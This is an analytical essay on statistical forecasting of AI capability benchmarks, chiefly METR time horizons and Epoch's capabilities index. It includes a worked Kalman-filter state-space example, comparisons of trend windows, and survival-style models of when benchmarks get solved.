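The winning model also benefits from hindsight. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, forecasters had no scores to fit a second line to, and few would have thought to include one. The winning model's success is good evidence that the trend changed, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster using fixed curves would have predicted the change.

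Epoch AI is also cautious about the cause, because developers began using more computation at answering time and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months, so "reasoning" covers several changes. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and training by reward works well. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not made a training priority. This could explain its steady trend, as could the shortage of earlier data.

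### Same fit, different futures

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) looks much further ahead than six months, which gives the curves more time to diverge. METR estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a line through the horizons. Moss combined these steps in one Bayesian model, which uses the individual results to estimate the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the path of ability over time. In this model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of human working time and a random part. The random part is included because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

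Moss tried four paths for ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve. A cross-validation score, which estimates how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points between them, and Moss concluded that the data could not tell them apart. They gave these dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work (a threshold that some forecasters use for fully automated coding):

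| Path | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic means are ten months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the further one. The linear model's interval for 125 years does not include the quadratic model's mean. An interval calculated from one curve leaves out the possibility that the curve is wrong, which is the main uncertainty in a long forecast. A forecaster can average the four, but the weights have to come from beliefs about what drives AI progress. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but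 the estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption.

One of the METR staff who replied below the post, apparently Thomas Kwa, pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the four curves to all the data, but their scores then differed by only about three points, too little to separate them. The longer history also has a visible kink, which all four fit poorly because each is a single smooth curve.

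Most of the exchange was about Moss's other claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. If tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, a model may have an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty but a lower success rate across all one-hour tasks, since the hardest ones pull the rate down. Moss first wrote that METR's method ignores this effect. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so the curve already reflects much of the variation, and Moss withdrew that description of the method.

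The estimates still differed widely for a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's, for all tasks, was about 5 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model, but it gave the best recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

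For a trend forecast, this dispute is mostly about a level shift. Moss says the shift changes the crossing dates by at most about a year, but the post's own figures show a change of 20 months for the linear model.

### A predicted plateau

In February 2026, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that growth had already begun to slow. It disputes METR's view that a sigmoid fit puts the inflection point far in the future, because its own sigmoid fit to METR's horizons puts that point in the past.

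METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The team fitted its sigmoid by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, where a 50% error is under two minutes for GPT-4 and 160 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The latest few models therefore almost determine the curve. The team acknowledged that the different measures of error made its comparison with METR's trend unfair. It also compared the curves only on the data used to fit them, where its sigmoid had the advantage of more parameters.

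The paper's other model gives a reason for the slowdown. It splits capability into a base part and a reasoning part, gives each its own S-curve and multiplies the two. A new component can keep total growth going as an older one matures, but growth fades if nothing follows the newest component. The predicted plateau therefore depends on no third component arriving. It also depends on multiplying the components, a choice the team said still needed substantial validation. The team's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

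Results from newer models soon cast doubt on the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve that starts near zero has its inflection point at half its ceiling. If the curve has already passed that point when it reaches Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, its ceiling must be below 640 minutes, or 10.7 hours. METR's corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, is 11 hours 59 minutes. The interval of 5 to 66 hours allows for a lower true value, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" that spring made such a low ceiling very hard to defend.

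The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from that spring can't be evidence against it. METR's version 1.1 chart ends before then, with Mythos Preview in May, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Reports on METR's harder suite of November 2026 describe continued growth rather than a plateau, though on different tasks.

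Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the paper to years of forecasts that solar installation was about to level off. The essay grants that all exponential growth ends, but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone fits a curve. It suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Under this assumption, if the AI trend is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

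The probability the rule gives depends on when the trend is assumed to have started. The essay counts from 2019. If the trend last changed with the speed-up of 2024, it was about two years old when METR measured Mythos Preview, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it changes within another two years.

### Choosing the window

The start date matters just as much when fitting a line. METR reported doubling times for three windows in January 2026. The last column extends each trend for one year from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes:

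| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The longest window combines the two versions of the suite because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. The pattern also appears on version 1.0 alone, where the doubling times are 196, 165 and 109 days. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196. An interval calculated within one window does not account for uncertainty about which window to use.

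Recent history favours the shorter windows. METR's original paper gave a headline doubling time of seven months, which implied growth of 2.4 times over nine months. In January 2026 one of its main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that the paper had also mentioned a possible faster pace since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, which implied growth of 3.5 to 8 times over the same period. The faster estimate rested on only six models but was much closer to what happened. This is a single episode, though, and it took place during an acceleration, when short windows do best.

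Short windows also give noisier slope estimates. For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the slope is roughly s√12 / (W√n), where W is the length of the window. Cutting the window to a third at the same rate of releases makes the standard error about five times as large. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes the same problem in the underlying measurements. The trend is clear over several years, but the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially.

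Measuring ability in human time can also cause part of a change in slope. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises from tasks that take humans 2 minutes to those that take 30. If AI ability improved steadily, the horizon would therefore move through that range very quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, so the trend since 2024 includes most of that range. The four records of 2025 are all above the range, and their doubling time of just under four months is longer than METR's 89 days.

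Four points are too few to settle the question, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The ECI doesn't use human working times, yet it also sped up in 2024, so that scale is unlikely to fully explain the speedup.

A forecaster may have reason to expect the older rate to return. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. A forecaster who accepts this argument should give the older data some weight, even if the trend fitted to the short window has forecast better so far.

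A forecaster who fits a trend only to a window of recent scores no longer assumes one constant growth rate. Fitting a line to data since 2024 gives every score in that period a weight of one and every earlier score a weight of zero, as though the growth rate changed abruptly when the window began. If the forecaster moves the start date forward each year, the estimated rate changes too, so the method is a crude way of letting the parameters drift. The window's length controls how fast they can drift, much as the gain does in a Kalman filter.

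A more gradual method is to give older scores less weight, for example by halving the weight for each year since the score. The forecaster then has to choose a rate of decay instead of a start date. An expanding-window test can compare several decay rates or window lengths. The best performer in that test is a tougher baseline for a state-space model than a line fitted to all the data since 2019.

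## Fitting a state-space model step by step

In a state-space model, the forecaster specifies how noisy the scores are and how fast the level and the growth rate can drift. These assumptions determine how much each old score counts, which the forecaster would set directly by picking a window or a rate of decay. The four METR records of 2025, which gave a straight-line forecast of about 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, are few enough to work through by hand.

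### The local linear trend with uneven gaps

AI companies don't release models at regular intervals. o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. The model therefore has to include the length of each gap. Let yₖ be the score of release k, xₖ the true level of the frontier, gₖ its growth rate per month, and Δ the months since the previous release. The local linear trend is then

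score: yₖ = xₖ + εₖ

level: xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Δgₖ₋₁ + ηₖ

slope: gₖ = gₖ₋₁ + ζₖ

The noise ε affects only one score, as when a model has a lucky set of test runs. The level shock η affects all later scores too, as when a company finds a better training method and its rivals copy it. The slope shock ζ changes the growth rate.

Three variances control the model. R is the variance of the noise in one score, while Q_x and Q_g are the variances that level shocks and slope shocks build up per month. Over a gap of Δ months, the shocks have these variances and covariance:

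Var(ζ) = Q_g Δ

Var(η) = Q_x Δ + Q_g Δ³/3

Cov(η, ζ) = Q_g Δ²/2

The Δ³ and Δ² terms account for the fact that the growth rate can change partway through a gap and move the level before the next release. They make one 12-month prediction give exactly the same result as twelve successive one-month predictions, so the forecast doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides up the time.

### Choosing variances for the example

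Horizons are again in base-2 logarithms. METR's 95% intervals for the four records imply noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.54 doublings, which is too high for comparing models tested on the same tasks.

A more direct guide is a comparison METR ran when it changed its testing software, measuring five models on the same tasks with the old and new systems. o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164. The typical difference across the five models is 0.36 doublings. If both measurements are equally noisy, each has a standard deviation of about 0.26 doublings. Some of that is a real effect of the software, but a new model may also happen to suit particular tasks, which would add noise. A standard deviation of 0.3 seems reasonable, so R = 0.09.

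The other two variances are closer to guesses. Setting Q_x = 0.01 lets level shocks build up to about 0.35 doublings over a year. Setting Q_g = 0.0008 lets the growth rate change over a year by about 0.1 doublings per month, roughly the difference between doubling every seven months and every four.

The filter starts the level at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, with variance R. It starts the growth rate at METR's original seven-month doubling time, or 0.143 doublings a month, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

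### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The filter carries five numbers from one release to the next: the estimated level x and slope g, their variances V_x and V_g, and their covariance C. It goes through three steps for each new score.

**Predict.** The filter moves the level forward along the current slope and increases the uncertainty:

x⁻ = x + Δg, g⁻ = g

V_x⁻ = V_x + 2ΔC + Δ²V_g + Q_x Δ + Q_g Δ³/3

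C⁻ = C + ΔV_g + Q_g Δ²/2

V_g⁻ = V_g + Q_g Δ

The minus sign marks a value calculated before using the new score. For o3 the gap is 1.68 months, so the predicted level is 5.91 + 1.68 × 0.143 = 6.15, or 71 minutes. The variance of the level grows from 0.090 to 0.136.

The next step compares the measurement with the forecast. The forecast error is v = y − x⁻, and its variance is F = V_x⁻ + R. METR measured o3 at 121 minutes, which is 6.92 on the log2 scale, so the error is 0.77 doublings. F is 0.226, so the standard deviation is 0.48 and the error is about 1.6 standard deviations.

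**Update.** The filter takes a share of the error into the level and another into the slope:

K_x = V_x⁻/F, K_g = C⁻/F

x = x⁻ + K_x v, g = g⁻ + K_g v

V_x = (1 − K_x)V_x⁻, C = (1 − K_x)C⁻, V_g = V_g⁻ − K_g C⁻

The level gain K_x is 0.136/0.226 = 0.60, so the estimated level rises by 60% of the error, to 6.61, or 98 minutes. The slope gain K_g is 0.079, so the estimated growth rate rises from 0.143 to 0.204 doublings a month, and the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4.9.

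The estimate of the unmeasured slope changes because the covariance C⁻ between level and slope is positive. If growth has been faster than estimated, the level will also be higher than predicted, so a surprisingly high score is evidence that both are higher than estimated.

| Release | Gap (months) | Predicted (min) | Measured (min) | Level gain | Level after update (min) | Doubling time after update (months) |
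|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 71 | 121 | 0.60 | 98 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 165 | 214 | 0.77 | 201 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 376 | 320 | 0.76 | 333 | 4.4 |

The gain is higher after a long gap because the level has had more time to drift, so the old estimate is less reliable. The gain depends on the variances and the release dates but not on the scores, so a forecaster could calculate every gain in the table before METR tested any of the models.

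*Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) notes that with these gains, the filter's estimates have the smallest possible mean squared error if the system is linear and its shocks are Gaussian. It also warns of "model mismatch", where the real process differs from the assumed one. The guarantee then no longer holds, and some mismatch is certain when modeling AI progress.

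The same paper describes the Kalman smoother, which uses later scores to improve earlier estimates. The smoother is useful for describing how growth changed during 2025. A forecaster testing past forecasts needs the filter's estimates instead, because the smoothed ones use scores from after the forecast date.

The three steps also work for several series at once, with matrices in place of the single variances. *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models under Forecast Uncertainty* (2025) presents this matrix form for the economic variables behind bank-loan defaults. A forecaster could track several benchmarks together and use an unexpected score on one to update the estimate for another.

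### Fixed lines and random walks as special cases

If Q_x and Q_g are both zero, the filter fits a fixed line. The gains shrink towards zero as scores accumulate, because each new score is a smaller part of the evidence. If the starting values are also vague enough to have no influence, the final estimates are exactly the least-squares estimates.

If Q_g is zero and Q_x is positive, the growth rate is constant but the level also changes randomly. This is called a random walk with drift, where the drift is the constant growth rate. If the frontier is well above its old trend, a fixed line predicts a return to that trend, while a random walk with drift predicts growth at the usual rate from the new level.

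If the scores also have no noise, the level gain is 1 and the forecast starts at the latest score. The best estimate of the growth rate then depends only on the first and last scores, because the last score already includes every shock in between. For the METR example, the estimate is (8.32 − 5.91)/8.97 = 0.269 doublings a month. The two middle records affect only the volatility estimate.

### How uncertainty grows with distance

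To forecast further ahead, the filter repeats the prediction step with no updates. (*CAST* (2026), a stock-trading system built on Kalman filters, forecasts prices several days ahead in this way.) The variance of the forecast error h months after the latest update is

Var(h) = R + V_x + 2hC + h²V_g + Q_x h + Q_g h³/3

The h² term comes from uncertainty about today's growth rate, and a forecast from a line with a fixed slope has it too. The h³ term comes from future changes in the growth rate. A slope shock u months from now affects growth for the remaining h − u months, so it moves the final level by h − u times its size. Squaring h − u and integrating over u from 0 to h gives h³/3.

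After the update for Claude Opus 4.5, the example has V_x = 0.068, C = 0.0097 and V_g = 0.0051. These are the contributions to the variance, in squared doublings:

| Source of uncertainty | 2.4 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 36 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new score | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Present level, with its link to the slope | 0.115 | 0.300 | 0.764 |
| Present slope | 0.029 | 0.733 | 6.601 |
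| Future level shocks | 0.024 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| Future slope shocks | 0.004 | 0.461 | 12.442 |
| Total | 0.262 | 1.704 | 20.256 |
| 80% interval, as a factor either way | 1.6 | 3.2 | 54 |

Slope drift is negligible over ten weeks. After 19 months it contributes more to the forecast variance than uncertainty about the present slope does, and after three years it makes up most of the variance. The 80% interval for November 2028, three years ahead, runs from 29 hours to about 87,000 hours (more than forty years of full-time work). With both kinds of drift set to zero and everything else unchanged, the upper end of the three-year interval is 4.4 times the median instead of 54 times.

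Part of that width is unrealistic. A slope that follows a random walk can become negative, and the example gives an 11% chance of a negative growth rate by November 2028, although a record can't fall. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025), which concerns measurements such as the political positions of legislators, describes a similar "variance explosion" in models whose hidden traits follow random walks. One remedy it mentions is to shrink the previous value slightly at each step, which stops the variance from building up.

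Applied to a growth rate, this gives a damped slope. Suppose the estimated growth rate of 0.227 doublings a month halves every 12 months. The expected gain over the next h months is then

(0.227/κ)(1 − e^(−κh)), where κ = ln 2/12

With damping, the forecast gains 2.0 doublings in the first year, compared with 2.7 for an undamped slope, and never gains more than 3.9 in total. Starting from 333 minutes, the central forecast flattens out at about 84 hours. Damping towards zero therefore builds in a plateau and is appropriate only when there is some reason to expect one.

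The model can instead pull the growth rate back towards a long-run average, such as one doubling every seven months. This would suit someone who thinks the speed-up since 2024 is temporary. The growth rate then stays within a limited range, and the forecast variance eventually grows in proportion to h instead of h³. However, this version adds two parameters to estimate from a short series, the average and the speed of return.

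### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Four methods give these forecasts from the same four records:

| Method | Forecast (min) | 80% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate between the last two records | 419 | none |
| Straight line through all four | 543 | 4.6 to 18 |
| Random walk with drift | 501 | 3.8 to 18 |
| Kalman filter with the variances above | 485 | 5.1 to 12.7 |

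For the random walk, the general formula reduces to Q_x(h + h²/T), where T is the length of the series, 8.97 months. Q_x, estimated from three gaps, is 0.119. The straight line and the random walk both need the wide multiplier used for very few observations, because they estimate their volatility from the same four points. The filter's interval is narrower mainly because its variances were fixed beforehand, which does not make it a better method.

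METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, and every forecast was too low. The straight line came closest, and extending the latest growth rate did worst. The filter did worse than the line because it gave extra weight to the slow growth between August and November, and growth was faster over the next three months.

All three intervals contain 719 minutes, but that figure includes METR's March 2026 correction and the four inputs don't. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6, calculated the same way as the inputs, was about 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes. The straight-line and random-walk intervals contain 870 minutes, but the filter's doesn't. An 80% interval should miss one time in five, so a single miss doesn't prove anything about the filter.

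The four records omit GPT-5.2, which METR added the day before Opus 4.6 came out, with a new record horizon of 394 minutes. GPT-5.2 was released 17 days after Opus 4.5, so the level gain is just 0.49, and the update raises the February forecast from 485 minutes to 510.

### Estimating the variances

The usual way to estimate the three variances is to choose the values under which the observed scores were most probable. The filter supplies everything this needs, since each cycle gives a forecast error v and its expected variance F:

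log-likelihood = −½ Σ [ln(2πFₖ) + vₖ²/Fₖ]

Variances that are too small make v²/F large whenever a forecast misses, and variances that are too large raise the ln F term. A computer tries many combinations of R, Q_x and Q_g, runs the filter for each and keeps the one with the highest total log-likelihood.

With four records the calculation tells us almost nothing. Here are the forecasts from the example under four settings, with 80% intervals:

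| Setting | 5 February 2026 (hours) | 24 November 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No drift in level or slope | 8.3 (5.6 to 12.3) | 40 (20 to 78) |
| Original variances | 8.1 (5.1 to 12.7) | 37 (11 to 117) |
| Ten times the slope variance Q_g | 7.8 (4.3 to 13.9) | 30 (2.3 to 391) |
| Original variances, vague starting slope | 8.7 (5.5 to 13.8) | 44 (13 to 142) |

The ten-week forecasts hardly differ. A year ahead, the interval spans a factor of about 4 with no drift and about 170 with the large slope variance. Yet the four scores are only 1.8 times as probable with no drift as with the large slope variance, so someone who already had a moderate belief in unstable growth would still have it after seeing these data.

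More data help less than one might expect. Imagine 15 scores, one every two months. The most direct trace of a changing growth rate is the difference between the gain in one gap and the gain in the next. With the example's variances, that difference has a variance of 0.584, made up of

- 6R = 0.540 from noise in the three scores;
- 2Q_x Δ = 0.040 from level shocks;
- (2/3)Q_g Δ³ = 0.004 from slope shocks.

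Slope drift makes up less than 1% of what the forecaster sees. For three scores a year apart, its share rises to 54%, because the drift has had time to build up. But 15 scores at two-month intervals cover only 28 months, enough for only one such comparison without overlap. A variance estimated from a single independent draw has a 95% interval from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times it. The full likelihood gives a somewhat better estimate because it also uses overlapping and intermediate comparisons, but the short span of the data still limits its precision.

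With so few scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate of Q_g is often exactly zero even when the true variance is not. The fitted model then has a constant growth rate with narrow intervals, but this does not by itself show that growth is steady.

The forecaster therefore has to choose a prior, a probability distribution for each variance, before fitting the model. Statements about growth are easier to judge than statements about Q_g. For example, if a forecaster thinks a doubling time of four months could plausibly become three or six within a year, the growth rate might change by about 0.08 doublings a month over that year, which implies a Q_g of roughly 0.0005. It is better to average forecasts over a range of such values than to use one, and to publish the range, since it largely determines the long-range intervals.

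Repeated tests of the same model can measure the score noise variance R directly, so only the other two variances have to be estimated from the time series.

### Evidence from 53 technologies

Another way to handle a short series is to use data from many other series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the unit costs of technologies including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Many of their series have only 15 or 20 yearly values, about as many as an AI benchmark has records.

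They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the constant yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. In the terms used above, the model is a local linear trend with no score noise and no slope drift. They assumed that all technologies follow this process, each with its own growth rate and volatility, so that they could combine the forecast errors from all technologies in one test.

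The test placed the forecaster at each past year in turn. Farmer and Lafond estimated μ from the latest m yearly changes, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. With m = 5 this produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility K̂, the standard deviation of its yearly changes, and derived how large the squared result should be at a distance of τ years:

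E[(error/K̂)²] = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The factor in front corrects for K̂ also being an estimate. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 at one year, 20 at five years and 200 at twenty. Typical errors are the square roots of these, or about 1.5, 4.5 and 14 times the yearly volatility.

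The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but their squares were about twice as large at every distance. Farmer and Lafond traced this to yearly changes that resemble their neighbours. They added a term that carries part of each shock into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

With a single value of θ = 0.63 for all technologies, the predicted errors agreed with the observed errors across the whole 20 years. The technologies had to share one value because estimates from individual series were very unreliable, with several at the extremes of −1 and 1. Without those extremes, the individual estimates averaged only 0.27.

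Many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over a year produces a θ of about 0.27 by itself. Matching the forecast errors requires a larger θ, so something else must be raising it. A slowly drifting growth rate could be the cause, since it also makes neighbouring changes similar, but the paper doesn't establish whether it is.

The results are mixed on whether a fixed or dynamic model is better. The random walk forecast better on average than a regression line, especially at short horizons, so letting the level change over time helped. Using θ to adjust the forecasts improved them by only a few percent, and θ was mainly useful for making the intervals wide enough. Errors also kept falling as the window grew from 4 to 16 years, as one would expect if growth rates are stable. If growth had drifted a lot, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse.

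In recent AI forecasting, by contrast, short windows have done better. There are a few reasons not to assume that benchmarks will be as stable as these 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose improvement over the full period was not statistically significant. No forecaster could have applied this screen at the time, and it probably removed some technologies that improved for a while and then stalled.

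AI is also outside the range of Farmer and Lafond's data. The fastest-improving technology in their set, DNA sequencing, improved at a logarithmic rate of 0.84 a year, while the straight line through METR's four records rises at 2.1 a year. They found that technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with the improvement rate accounting for 87% of the variation in volatility. If that pattern extends to AI, forecast intervals based on a few months of steady progress are likely to be too narrow.

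Adding a second explanatory variable may improve such forecasts only slightly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared trends over time with trends in cumulative production and found only a slight advantage for production. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Dynamic forecasts of AI capability

Searches of the preprint literature found no forecast of AI capability that uses a state-space model, a dynamic item-response model or a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves). One may exist in a blog or forum post. The nearest published work carefully estimates each AI model's ability, then forecasts by extending a fixed curve.

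*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its straight-line method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

*BRIDGE* (2026) starts from item-response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It converts difficulty into human working time, picks the most able AI model in each two-month release window, and fits an exponential trend that doubles about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian also use item-response theory, but their model does not use release dates. They only plot the estimated horizons against time afterwards.

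Researchers in other fields have used dynamic item-response models for years. According to *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, some early work on the US Congress estimated legislators' positions separately for each period, and later work let the positions follow a polynomial in time. A straight line captured most of the movement. More flexible methods let each position follow a random walk.

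A legislator can change position between votes, but a released AI model with fixed weights keeps the same ability, so what changes over time is the frontier from which new models come. A dynamic version would set each model's ability to the frontier's level on the model's release date plus a model-specific deviation, and let the frontier follow a local linear trend.

Moss's joint model of METR's data is already close to a state-space model. Replacing its four fixed paths with a drifting level and slope would be a modest change to the code. The thousands of individual task results would then let us estimate each AI model's ability much more precisely than a single published horizon does. They would add very little information about how fast the growth rate drifts, because that estimate still depends on about two dozen release dates.

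## Forecasting when a record or threshold will come

A state-space model gives a range of scores for a chosen date. Forecasters often need the reverse, a range of dates for a chosen score or for the next record. They can model the event hazard directly and ignore the scores, or they can derive the date from a model of how the score drifts. Both methods describe the same events, so forecasters can check one against the other.

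### Survival and unsolved benchmarks

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It follows from the hazard h:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant λ per month, the probability that the event has not happened by month t is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the median wait is 0.69/λ months. For data in whole months, S(t) is the product of each month's chance of no event. At a monthly hazard of 10%, for example, 28% of benchmarks remain unsolved after a year.

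Suppose a forecaster follows ten benchmarks. Models solved four of them, after 10, 14, 20 and 28 months. The other six are still unsolved at ages of 6, 12, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. Those six are censored in time, much as METR's reading of "at least 16 hours" was censored in score. In the likelihood, a benchmark solved at age t contributes h(t)S(t), the probability density of being solved at that age, and one still unsolved at age t contributes S(t), the probability of remaining unsolved that long.

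If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of events divided by the total time at risk. Here, 4 events in 174 months at risk give a hazard of 0.023 a month and a median wait of 30 months. Leaving out the six unsolved benchmarks would give 4 events in 72 months and a median wait of 12.5 months, which would greatly overestimate the speed of AI progress.

A list of benchmarks compiled today can cause the same error in the other direction. It will probably contain too many old benchmarks that lasted, because people stopped using the ones that models solved quickly. Forecasters should select each benchmark by a rule they could have applied when it was released.

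### Laplace's rule

Estimating a hazard as events divided by time gives zero for anything that hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by treating every success rate as equally likely beforehand. After n successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (n + 1)/(T + 2).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that when trials are stretches of time, the rule's forecast depends on how long each trial is. For a region with no earthquakes in the past ten years, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade if a trial is a decade, and 48% if a trial is a year. The forecasts differ because changing the trial length changes the prior. Before any data, the decade version gives a quiet decade a 50% chance, while the yearly version gives it 9%.

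They instead treat events as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate λ, and use a prior proportional to 1/λ. This prior is the same whether time is in days or years. After n events in time T, the rate has a gamma distribution with mean n/T, and averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives

P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^(−n)

The formula would make an event impossible when n = 0, so one "virtual" event is added and the exponent becomes −(n + 1). The exponent stays at −n if the forecaster chose to start the observation period at the first event, because that event was certain to be included and so provides no information about the rate.

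The prior matters most when there are few events. Using the three large earthquakes in Chile since 2010, Sevilla and Erdil calculate a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the 14 since 1906, their method gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

If a benchmark has gone unsolved for two years, the time-invariant rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will be solved in the next year. Astral Codex Ten applied the same arithmetic to the end of a trend. One in three is too high for a test that people expected to last a decade, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly in such cases.

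Tom Davidson's "semi-informative" priors, which he proposed in 2021 for forecasting general AI, address this problem. The forecaster sets the chance of success in the first period by comparing the goal with other ambitious technical goals. If that chance is p a year, then with one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after T years without success is 1/(1/p + T). With p at 5%, a benchmark that has gone unsolved for two years has a 4.5% chance of being solved in the third.

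All these rules are flawed for AI benchmarks because their hazard can only fall until the event happens. If the best score on a test climbs from 40% to 85% without reaching a 90% threshold, the rules treat the whole climb as time without an event and lower the estimated chance of a crossing.

### Letting the rate drift

A gamma-Poisson model with discounting allows the rate to change. The forecaster describes the current rate by a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b, so that its mean is a/b. The shape a acts as a count of past events and b as the number of periods in which they occurred. After each new period with n events, the update is

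a_new = δa + n, b_new = δb + 1

The discount δ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying both a and b by δ keeps the mean rate the same but widens the distribution around it, which gives the old estimate less weight. The new mean equals the old mean plus the forecast error times 1/b_new, which acts as a gain, as in the Kalman filter. With δ = 0.7, the gain settles at 30%, and all past evidence never carries more weight than 3.3 periods of data. With δ = 1, the model assumes a constant rate.

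The chance of no event in the next t periods is (1 + t/b)^(−a), which is the Sevilla and Erdil formula with discounted counts. The formula assumes the rate stays fixed over those t periods, so a longer forecast should discount further for each future period.

When there is a definite pool of unsolved benchmarks, a discrete-time logit hazard fits better. Each benchmark still unsolved at the start of month k has the same chance hₖ of falling during it, and

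logit(hₖ) = αₖ, αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ζₖ

where the shock ζₖ lets the intercept follow a random walk. In the hypothetical pool of 100 benchmarks from earlier, the raw hazard doubled in March from 10% to 20%. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, an approximate Kalman update puts March at 15%, because a chance cluster of solutions could account for part of the rise. The model can also include explanatory variables, although Costa's attempt to use training compute in this role failed for lack of data.

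### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

An Epoch AI data insight from July 2026 lists release dates and ECI scores for models since GPT-4. GPT-4 led for 352 days. No later model has led for more than 98 days, and the median lead has been about seven weeks.

The number of records depends on whether one counts models or release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026, and both beat every earlier model, so they count as two records by model or one by date.

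| Half-year | Records by model | Records by date |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| July–December 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| January–June 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 5 | 4 |
| January–June 2026 | 6 | 3 |
| **Constant rate per half-year** | **4.4** | **3.2** |
| **Current rate with a discount of 0.7** | **4.8** | **3.2** |

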